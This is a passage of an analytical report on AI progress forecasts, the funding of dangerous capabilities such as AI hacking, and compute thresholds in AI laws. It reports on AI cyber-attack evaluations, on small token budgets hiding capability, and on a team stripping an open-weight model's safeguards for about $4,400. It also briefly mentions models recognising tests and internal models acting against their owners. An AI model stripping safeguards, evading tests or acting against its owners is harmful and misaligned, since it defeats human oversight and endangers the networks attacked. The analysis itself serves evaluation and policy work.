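Growth here means growth in the logarithm of a quantity. A 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. λ measures how strongly experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Because γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

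The researchers tested one part of this with two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Correcting for the inefficient training of some models improved the fit. The test supports a constant γ but does not show that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

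Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth in compute slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, this milestone would come seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

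In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress would eventually stop if compute stopped growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which it would not. The pace of progress in this model depends on the amount of research compute, with an exponent of one half, so four times as much compute doubles the pace. If compute stops growing, progress continues at the same pace, or faster as more capable AI makes research more productive. The exponent and a tenfold rise in research productivity over the period the model covers are both assumptions.

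METR's study of Anthropic provides some evidence on this dispute. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up at Anthropic. Whitfill and colleagues' assumptions imply that progress can keep speeding up only if compute grows faster, so the finding counts against their model. The finding is not decisive, because their model also includes compute for experiments, and Anthropic spent about five times as much on research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. METR also noted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

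Vladimir Nesov considered a longer slowdown in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He estimated that the compute of frontier training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year. The system for GPT-4 had about 24,000 chips in 2022, compared with 400,000–500,000 much faster ones at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. He estimated that building Abilene's computing capacity would cost $22–28 billion. To stay on trend, a training system would need to cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thought the 2030 figure impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

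Nesov expected that without more money, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase he projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years, until about 2050. Developers would also be short of natural text to train on. Nesov doubted that RL could make up for this, since in 2025 there was little public evidence that it did more than bring out abilities a model already had. The solution of a Millennium Prize problem the following year makes that doubt harder to defend, though it does not show how RL will scale.

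Several readers disputed the size and timing of the slowdown. One expected chip factories to keep expanding and estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Nesov replied that lower profit margins for chip makers could shorten that by about three years, but only once. Another reader expected progress to lag behind compute because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress might not become obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

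### METR's faster trend

METR's results show time horizons growing faster than before, contrary to these slowdown forecasts. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that they were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold on the older trend. The best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check.

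Several forecasts from earlier in 2026 now look too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster at METR, said the old trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projected that AI would complete well-defined software tasks of several days by 2030. A 27-hour horizon is more than three working days, so models reached that level about four years early, though only with 50% reliability.

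*METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that time horizons would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of compute spending. Ord gave much the same reason for expecting the cheap gains from RL to run out. Horizons were still growing tenfold a year in November, so 2027 will be the more important test of this explanation.

Starting from 27 hours, and counting a month of work as 167 hours, Whitfill and colleagues' rule gives these dates for a one-month horizon:

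| Current doubling time | Compute keeps growing fivefold a year | Spending stops growing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | Early 2030 |
| 7 months | Mid-2028 | Early 2033 |

A spending freeze would delay the milestone of one-month tasks by more than two years, even on the faster trend. But if time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until a slowdown in 2028, as in OpenAI's projections, models will reach that milestone before the slowdown begins.

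These dates refer to tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much weaker results on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of real tasks that AI can do. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, where agents in October 2026 succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was therefore probably a few hours at most, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI had grown much more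 slowly since June than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement from a lower starting point. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. Because they succeeded more often on tasks about twice as long, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's criticism is therefore stronger on how much agents can do now than on how quickly they are improving.

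### What would show which forecast is right

The best public models should reach time horizons of about 270 hours by November 2027 if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 90 hours if growth returns to a seven-month doubling time. To distinguish between these growth rates, METR will need much longer tasks and people who can spend weeks on each one to establish how long it takes. OpenAI's records of real work could provide a second test, especially if they show agents completing week-long tasks at 80% reliability.

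In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a chance of more than 50% that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement. Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%. The first clear test of Kokotajlo's forecast will come in 2027, when he expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that year to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation is 2040.

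The slowdown models need a different test because nobody can observe their main prediction until compute growth falls. The forecasts Vanguard collected show hyperscaler spending levelling off from 2027. If that happens and developers' own compute growth slows too, Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts that horizon growth will slow soon afterwards, delayed only by the time needed to train and release new models. Nesov's reader would allow two or three years for this delay. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months for longer than that, algorithmic progress would have to depend much less on growing compute than Whitfill and colleagues assume. Outsiders could judge this dependence much sooner if developers published the compute they used for training and experiments alongside each model's results.

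## Which dangerous capabilities get paid for

Few paying customers want a model that can break into a hospital's computers or help design a weapon. The inequality p(v − c)N > F still doesn't rule out someone building one, because a dangerous capability can attract money in three ways.

A dangerous capability can be a by-product of a profitable one. Programming and hacking draw on much the same knowledge, so a developer that trains a model to program also gets some hacking skill at almost no extra cost, which puts F for hacking close to zero.

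A buyer, usually a state, may also want the dangerous capability itself. A state that values a capability at $1 billion doesn't need millions of uses to justify paying for it.

Someone can also add a dangerous capability to an existing model. The original developer may have spent billions of dollars on general training, but the addition may cost only thousands or millions, which small companies and some criminal groups can afford.

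The amount of warning depends on where the money comes from. When a dangerous capability is a by-product of a profitable one, outsiders can follow the profitable one through benchmark scores and sales, but the developer itself may discover the dangerous one only when it tests the finished model. Everyone else then has until a less careful developer catches up to prepare for it. A state's plan to build autonomous aircraft usually appears in budgets years ahead, but a secret software project may give no warning. A cheap addition to an existing model needs no new data centre or share sale that outsiders could notice, and a team may finish it within weeks, so the last public warning is the release of the general model that the team adapted.

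### Hacking as a by-product of programming

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic had not trained it on such tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the skill to the model's general programming ability, because a model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it.

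Hacking with a model involves two separate skills. One is finding a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could use. The other is writing an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner never allowed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at writing exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

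Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million of free use of the model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar one.

The head start was short. On 9 June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) notes that this came just over a week after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Vetted partners got Mythos 5. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In its safety report on the two models, Anthropic found that this left Fable 5 at about the level of Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher.

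Anthropic could therefore sell the programming skill while blocking much of the hacking skill. But it had to pay for the safeguards, and it built the hacking skill whether or not anyone wanted to buy it.

### How large the jump was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using the same approach as the ECI. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a flaw. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

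Epoch found that sceptics were partly right to argue that the two models were about equally good, because some published comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks, which hid the difference between them.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch examined, the number of recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had begun to spend far more on looking for them, partly with free credits from Anthropic, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

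The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This is only one project, but the earlier AI searches make it a useful comparison. Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws may mostly be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, both of which save people time.

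### How a small budget hides a capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied how much a user's spending changes the results. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested how well seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 could attack two simulated networks. One imitated a company's network and took 32 steps to defeat, and the other imitated an industrial control system and took seven.

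With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were running out. Buying the extra tokens required no special technical skill. Even the best models completed fewer than two of the seven industrial steps on average.

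AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack on a whole company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network is an easy target, since the model starts with access to it, no defenders respond, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The result shows that the model is a threat to small, poorly protected networks, but not what it could do against a well-defended one.

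A second study, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, used shorter tasks and more of them. AISI worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI security, and each ran its own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the models a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work so they could keep going. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

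Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two figures, so each doubling adds between five and six points. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens might report a low risk, although a user who spent a few more dollars could succeed in almost a third of attempts.

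Token budgets also had large effects in other tests. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In a later AISI study, no model completed the 32-step network with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have missed that some models could complete it.

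Extra spending does not help on every task. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models stopped improving within the standard budget on HealthBench, a medical test. The institute thinks a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. Easy checking, which attracts investment to programming, therefore also helps hacking improve with more spending.

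### Cost per success

An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model. Irregular proposes a measure that takes this into account:

cost per success = cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

Suppose a model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts when each has a budget of $1, in 5% at $10 and in 10% at $50. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the average cost per success is $1,000 at the smallest budget, $200 at the middle one and $500 at the largest. The smallest budget is an expensive way to get a success because most attempts end before the model makes much progress. At the largest, the user keeps paying for many attempts after they have gone wrong.

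A tester who makes 20 attempts at $1 each has only about a 2% chance of seeing a success, and may conclude that the capability does not exist. Spending $10 on each of the 20 attempts raises that chance to 64%. A buyer who values one success at $100,000 could afford hundreds of times as many attempts.

Anthropic measured such a case when it tested whether Opus 4.6 could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits, or about $2,000 each. Finding the flaws had cost about a tenth as much as exploiting them. The exploits were crude and worked only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections.

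AISI has not published the cost of completing its 32-step network. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, and Mythos Preview's token prices were five times as high, which suggests about $425 per attempt. At three successes in ten, that would be about $1,400 per success. Many readers took the price of one Mythos Preview attempt to be $12,500, but Crosley (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* that this figure prices all 100 million tokens as output. Most of an agent's tokens are input, which costs much less.

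AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later. If each attempt cost the same as before, the cost of a success would fall to about $700. The newer version also completed the industrial network, which no model had done before. Anthropic had not released a new model in the meantime, so someone watching only product launches would have missed the improvement.

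### How soon an open-weight model catches up

A company can monitor how customers use a closed model and block those who misuse it. Once it publishes a model's weights, it loses that control. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with older closed models that performed about as well on short tasks:

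| Models compared | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open-weight | 100-million-token run, closed | 100-million-token run, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | $85 | $46 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | $85 | $1.19 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models always completed. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so a user might pay more or less.

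DeepSeek's model was about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5, but it did not get as far on the 32-step network as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A low price per attempt is no advantage on tasks the model never completes.

Crosley reports that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed the network in one of ten attempts later in July. That was just over three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

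In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that open-weight models, the best of which was GLM-5.3, were six to seven months behind in hacking. According to Crosley, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had estimated in September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. The estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. CAISI had found earlier that GLM-5.2 was less capable at hacking than Opus 4.8, a model already on sale to the public.

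GLM-5.3 also shows how much a developer can add to an existing model. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3*, its published description of the model, that it kept GLM-5.2's base model and that every gain came from further training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real flaws, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. AISI dates GLM-5.2 to June 2026, and GLM-5.3 followed in August.

It is unclear whether Z.ai set out to improve its model's hacking. The company writes that the skill "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up further training, which suggests it was a by-product. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are deliberately training their open-weight models for such tasks. Z.ai has not published the cost of the additional training, but it did not have to pay for a new base model.

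Z.ai first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then published the weights two weeks later. The model has safeguards, but Crosley reports that an Anthropic team removed them with about $4,400 of compute, despite having no experience of this work. The team estimated that experienced people would need only $1,200. Other developers published versions without safeguards within days of the release. Safeguards on an open-weight model therefore add little to an attacker's costs.

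### Biological models have a small market and a small bill

Many specialised biology models work with proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. Their customers are mostly drug companies and research laboratories, a much smaller market than the tens of millions of people who write software. The models are also far cheaper to train.

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At six operations per parameter for each letter, training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, the run cost about $2.2 million, compared with $1–4 billion for a frontier language model. Even if experiments and trial runs took ten times as much compute as the final run, compute for the whole project would have cost about $24 million.

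A small market therefore does not prevent investment. A charity, a university consortium or a government can pay for such a model without expecting sales, and the amount is too small to stand out in national figures on AI spending. Forecasts based on the largest training runs would miss the model.

The small market makes it easier to leave dangerous data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants, and most users lose little because they want the model for other work. Developers of programming models can't do this as easily, because the skill their customers pay for includes knowing how software fails. But leaving out data protects the public only if every capable developer does it, and many states can afford to spend tens of millions of dollars on a model of their own.

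General models are also becoming common in biology. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using language models, almost as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The acknowledgements don't show what the models did, and some models may only have corrected the English. But if general models take over more of the scientific work, dangerous biological capabilities will increasingly be a by-product of general models too, and their funding will no longer depend on the small market for specialised tools.

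A model also provides only part of what a biological attack would need. Better software does not reduce the cost of laboratory skill, materials and testing, and this cost is much harder to estimate than the cost of a training run.

### Military systems and buyers with large budgets

States pay for military capabilities that have no ordinary customers. For the 2026 financial year, the US Department of Defense requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In 2025 it also signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together the contracts could reach $800 million, less than 2% of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026.

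The government is therefore a small customer for general models, and businesses and consumers pay most of the cost of developing them. The government can concentrate its own money on what the market does not supply, such as secret data, connections to weapons and field testing.

AI models also gain some military skills without any state funding. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested general models on work that intelligence analysts and weapons engineers do. Mythos Preview located outdoor photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, had a median error of 151 kilometres on a similar but not identical task.

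The models did less well at engineering. They wrote flight software for a simulated drone. With software from the best model, Opus 5, the drone reached its target in 20% of 540 launches across all settings. None of the models could consistently handle the hardest settings. Simulations leave out the problems of real hardware, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of what any of them could do on a battlefield.

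Anthropic argues that what protects people is often "not secrecy so much as cost", because information that could identify and locate them is often public or cheap to buy, but employing analysts to search through it has been expensive. In one of its tests, an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read the typical set of messages, while Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in about 11 minutes. A state that already has analysts could watch more people, and a small group could do analysis it could never have afforded.

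Software companies have relied on a similar barrier. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox's maker Mozilla, explains that the industry aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with "functionally unlimited budgets", mostly states, could afford them. It never expected to eliminate exploits entirely. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned six releases' worth of Firefox security fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, so Mozilla can give attackers less time by delivering fixes sooner. Attacks using flaws nobody else knows about may still cost far more.

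### Models that are not for sale

Released products don't show everything companies have paid to build. Mythos Preview existed for some time before the public could use a model of its class, and outsiders first learned of it through a data leak in March 2026.

A company can have a financial reason to build a model even if it never sells access to it. It can use the model to write software and speed up its own research, then earn the return through later products. It can also give the model a much larger token budget than most customers could afford, paying only the cost of running the chips instead of the list price. An internal model can still be dangerous because it might act against its owner's wishes, and thieves or spies might steal it.

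A forecaster who looks only at public products will therefore see a dangerous capability late. Secrecy also makes the lag between closed and open-weight models hard to interpret. If the best closed model is already six months old when it goes on sale, an open-weight model that matches it four months later is ten months behind the leading company. Defenders benefit from the extra six months only if the company tells them what is coming or gives them early access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

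### Whether unprofitable dangers go unbuilt

Hacking is a clear example of a dangerous capability that investors won't leave alone. Anthropic didn't need a mass market for attacks to build Mythos Preview, because customers wanted its programming skill. Defenders also pay for hacking ability. Crosley describes the writer Drew Breunig's argument that securing a system requires its owner to spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers do. If that is right, better defence increases demand for models that are good at finding exploits.

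One could still defend the weaker claim that a dangerous capability will do little harm if using it isn't profitable. There is some evidence for this. In polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos, US adults were no more likely to report a cyber incident in September 2026 than in June, when Fable 5 came out. But people often don't notice attacks, a survey of adults misses most attacks on companies and governments, and Fable 5 has safeguards that GLM-5.3's altered versions lack. Axios also reports that researchers at the security company Dream say attackers used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government in August.

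The hopeful claim is most plausible for a capability that doesn't come with any profitable skill, that no state wants and that would be expensive to add. If such a capability required $5 billion of laboratory experiments and the only interested buyers were criminals with $1 million, nobody would build it. If the $5 billion were instead all for compute, and algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, the cost would fall to $1 million in less than four years. Laboratory experiments are unlikely to get cheaper nearly that fast, so a capability that depends on them would stay too expensive for those buyers for much longer.

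## Laws that use spending or compute to decide who is covered

A law on dangerous AI has to define which developers it covers. Basing coverage on whether a model has a dangerous capability is difficult, because developers can test for one only once training is under way or finished, and the tests may miss it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that if finding a danger brought a developer under the law, the developer would gain by not looking for it.

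Developers plan a model's compute and budget before they train it. Assuming six operations per parameter for each training token, a company can calculate that a model with 100 billion parameters will pass 10²⁵ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 167 trillion. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, under the introductory text of the EU's AI Act, developers are expected to know before they finish a model whether it will pass the law's compute threshold, because they have to allocate the compute in advance.

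CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives further reasons to use compute. It is fairly easy to measure and verify, and it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type. A high limit also exempts small developers automatically. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators can track which companies are preparing them.

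### The limits in each law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets the AI Act's threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The *EU AI Act* requires developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and attack. Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation.

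California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics objected that cheaper compute would soon bring many more models under the law, so legislators added a second condition, a compute cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. The new law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but replaces the cost condition with a revenue test that determines which companies have heavier duties.

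The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York switched to California's revenue test before the act took effect, and Illinois adopted the same test in SB 315.

| Law | Basic trigger | Trigger for heavier duties | Status |
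|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute | None | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | A frontier model and over $100 million of compute | None | Replaced before it took effect |
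| New York RAISE Act, amended | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly revenue above $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Yearly revenue above $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028 |

Under the three state laws, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, for example when it loses control of a model and someone is hurt. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

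Developers with more than $500 million of revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the laws define as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The plan must cover models that the company uses only internally, and the company must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

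The fines are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut the maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The change from compute cost to revenue also reduced some companies' obligations. A start-up that raises $2 billion and trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before it has anything to sell would have met New York's original test. Under the amended act it has only the basic duties and faces no fines, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits fines to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Illinois General Assembly's bill limited its fines in the same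 way.

Revenue tests also take effect late, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. If a company earns $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, its heavier duties start only in January 2028.

### How fixed limits lose their meaning

As algorithms improve, a developer needs less compute to build the same capability, so the capability eventually falls below any fixed threshold:

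years until it falls below = log(compute needed now ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

For a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, three of the published estimates of algorithmic efficiency give these results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
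| 10 times | 1.0 | 10²³ FLOP |

A dangerous skill that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore stay above the American threshold for one to two years, after which a developer could build a model with the same skill without being covered. The compute needed may fall more slowly for small developers if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of the largest efficiency gains need large training runs.

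A dollar limit stops covering a given capability sooner than a compute threshold does, because chips also get cheaper. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million. At the recent rate of improvement in price-performance, the same run would cost about $45 million two years later, so a compute threshold would still cover it but a $100 million limit would not. A dollar limit therefore keeps the law focused on the biggest spenders. With efficiency tripling each year, the cost of building a given capability falls tenfold in about 1.5 years, while the compute required takes 2.1 years to fall that much.

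More and more models are passing the compute thresholds. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful exceed 10²⁶ FLOP now, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's lower threshold within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with few technical experts would have to spread their attention over many ordinary models, while some dangerous ones remained below the threshold.

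### What training compute leaves out

Spending more on inference does not change a model's training compute, so it would not change whether a law with a training-compute threshold covers the model. Yet a larger token budget made models clearly better at AISI's simulated network attacks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, which OpenAI released around the time of the SB 1047 veto. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Research from Microsoft suggested it had about 100 billion parameters, though this may be wrong. At that size, a conventional model would need the 167 trillion training tokens calculated above to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so o1-mini almost certainly fell well short. A company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and each would still be below the threshold.

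The state laws count compute for RL and other further training, but developers still have to decide what else to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for initial training and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for RL, a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵. If another model used 10²⁵ FLOP to write some of the training text, counting that compute brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶, just over the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers also have to decide whether to count failed runs that they restart. The definitions in the state laws don't settle either question, and if regulators in different states interpret them differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

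Distillation makes the compute count even less informative. The first version of New York's act covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, but the amended act has no such rule. If distillation took 3% of the teacher's training compute, as it did for DistilBERT, a developer could distil a 10²⁷-FLOP model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for about $30 million. The EU's threshold and New York's first version would cover the distilled model, but current state laws probably would not.

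These laws apply to whoever trains the model, so a developer cannot avoid them by renting chips. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only host other developers' models are exempt. New York's act does not require data centre owners to report separately, so the state has no second figure to check the developer's count against.

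Whether a developer rents or owns its chips matters more for a cost trigger. Renting can cost about twice as much as owning, so the same training run might cost an owner $60 million and a renter $120 million. A $100 million limit would then cover only the renter, unless the law used one chip price to calculate everyone's costs.

The state laws also seem to leave out people who adapt someone else's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On a plain reading, the Anthropic team that removed GLM-5.3's safeguards for $4,400 would not have become a frontier developer by doing so, and neither would a criminal group that did the same.

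### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose a law that covers companies based on how much they spend on research. Their sample text would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the amount only as an illustration.

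They argue that legislators would have to revise this trigger less often, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. It would also suit dangers that don't come from any single model. For example, a spy might steal an important training method, an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor other models, or a company might combine a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker model that knows a lot.

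A law that applied to companies rather than models would not need to define when an altered model becomes a new one. The developer could report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and report major decisions in between. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation. The law supervises banks because a bank's conduct can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas it approves each medicine individually because medicines rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory.

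The state laws already do part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. They require plans that cover internal governance, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. But these duties apply only to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that spent $5 billion a year on research but kept every model below that threshold would fall under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal but not the state laws.

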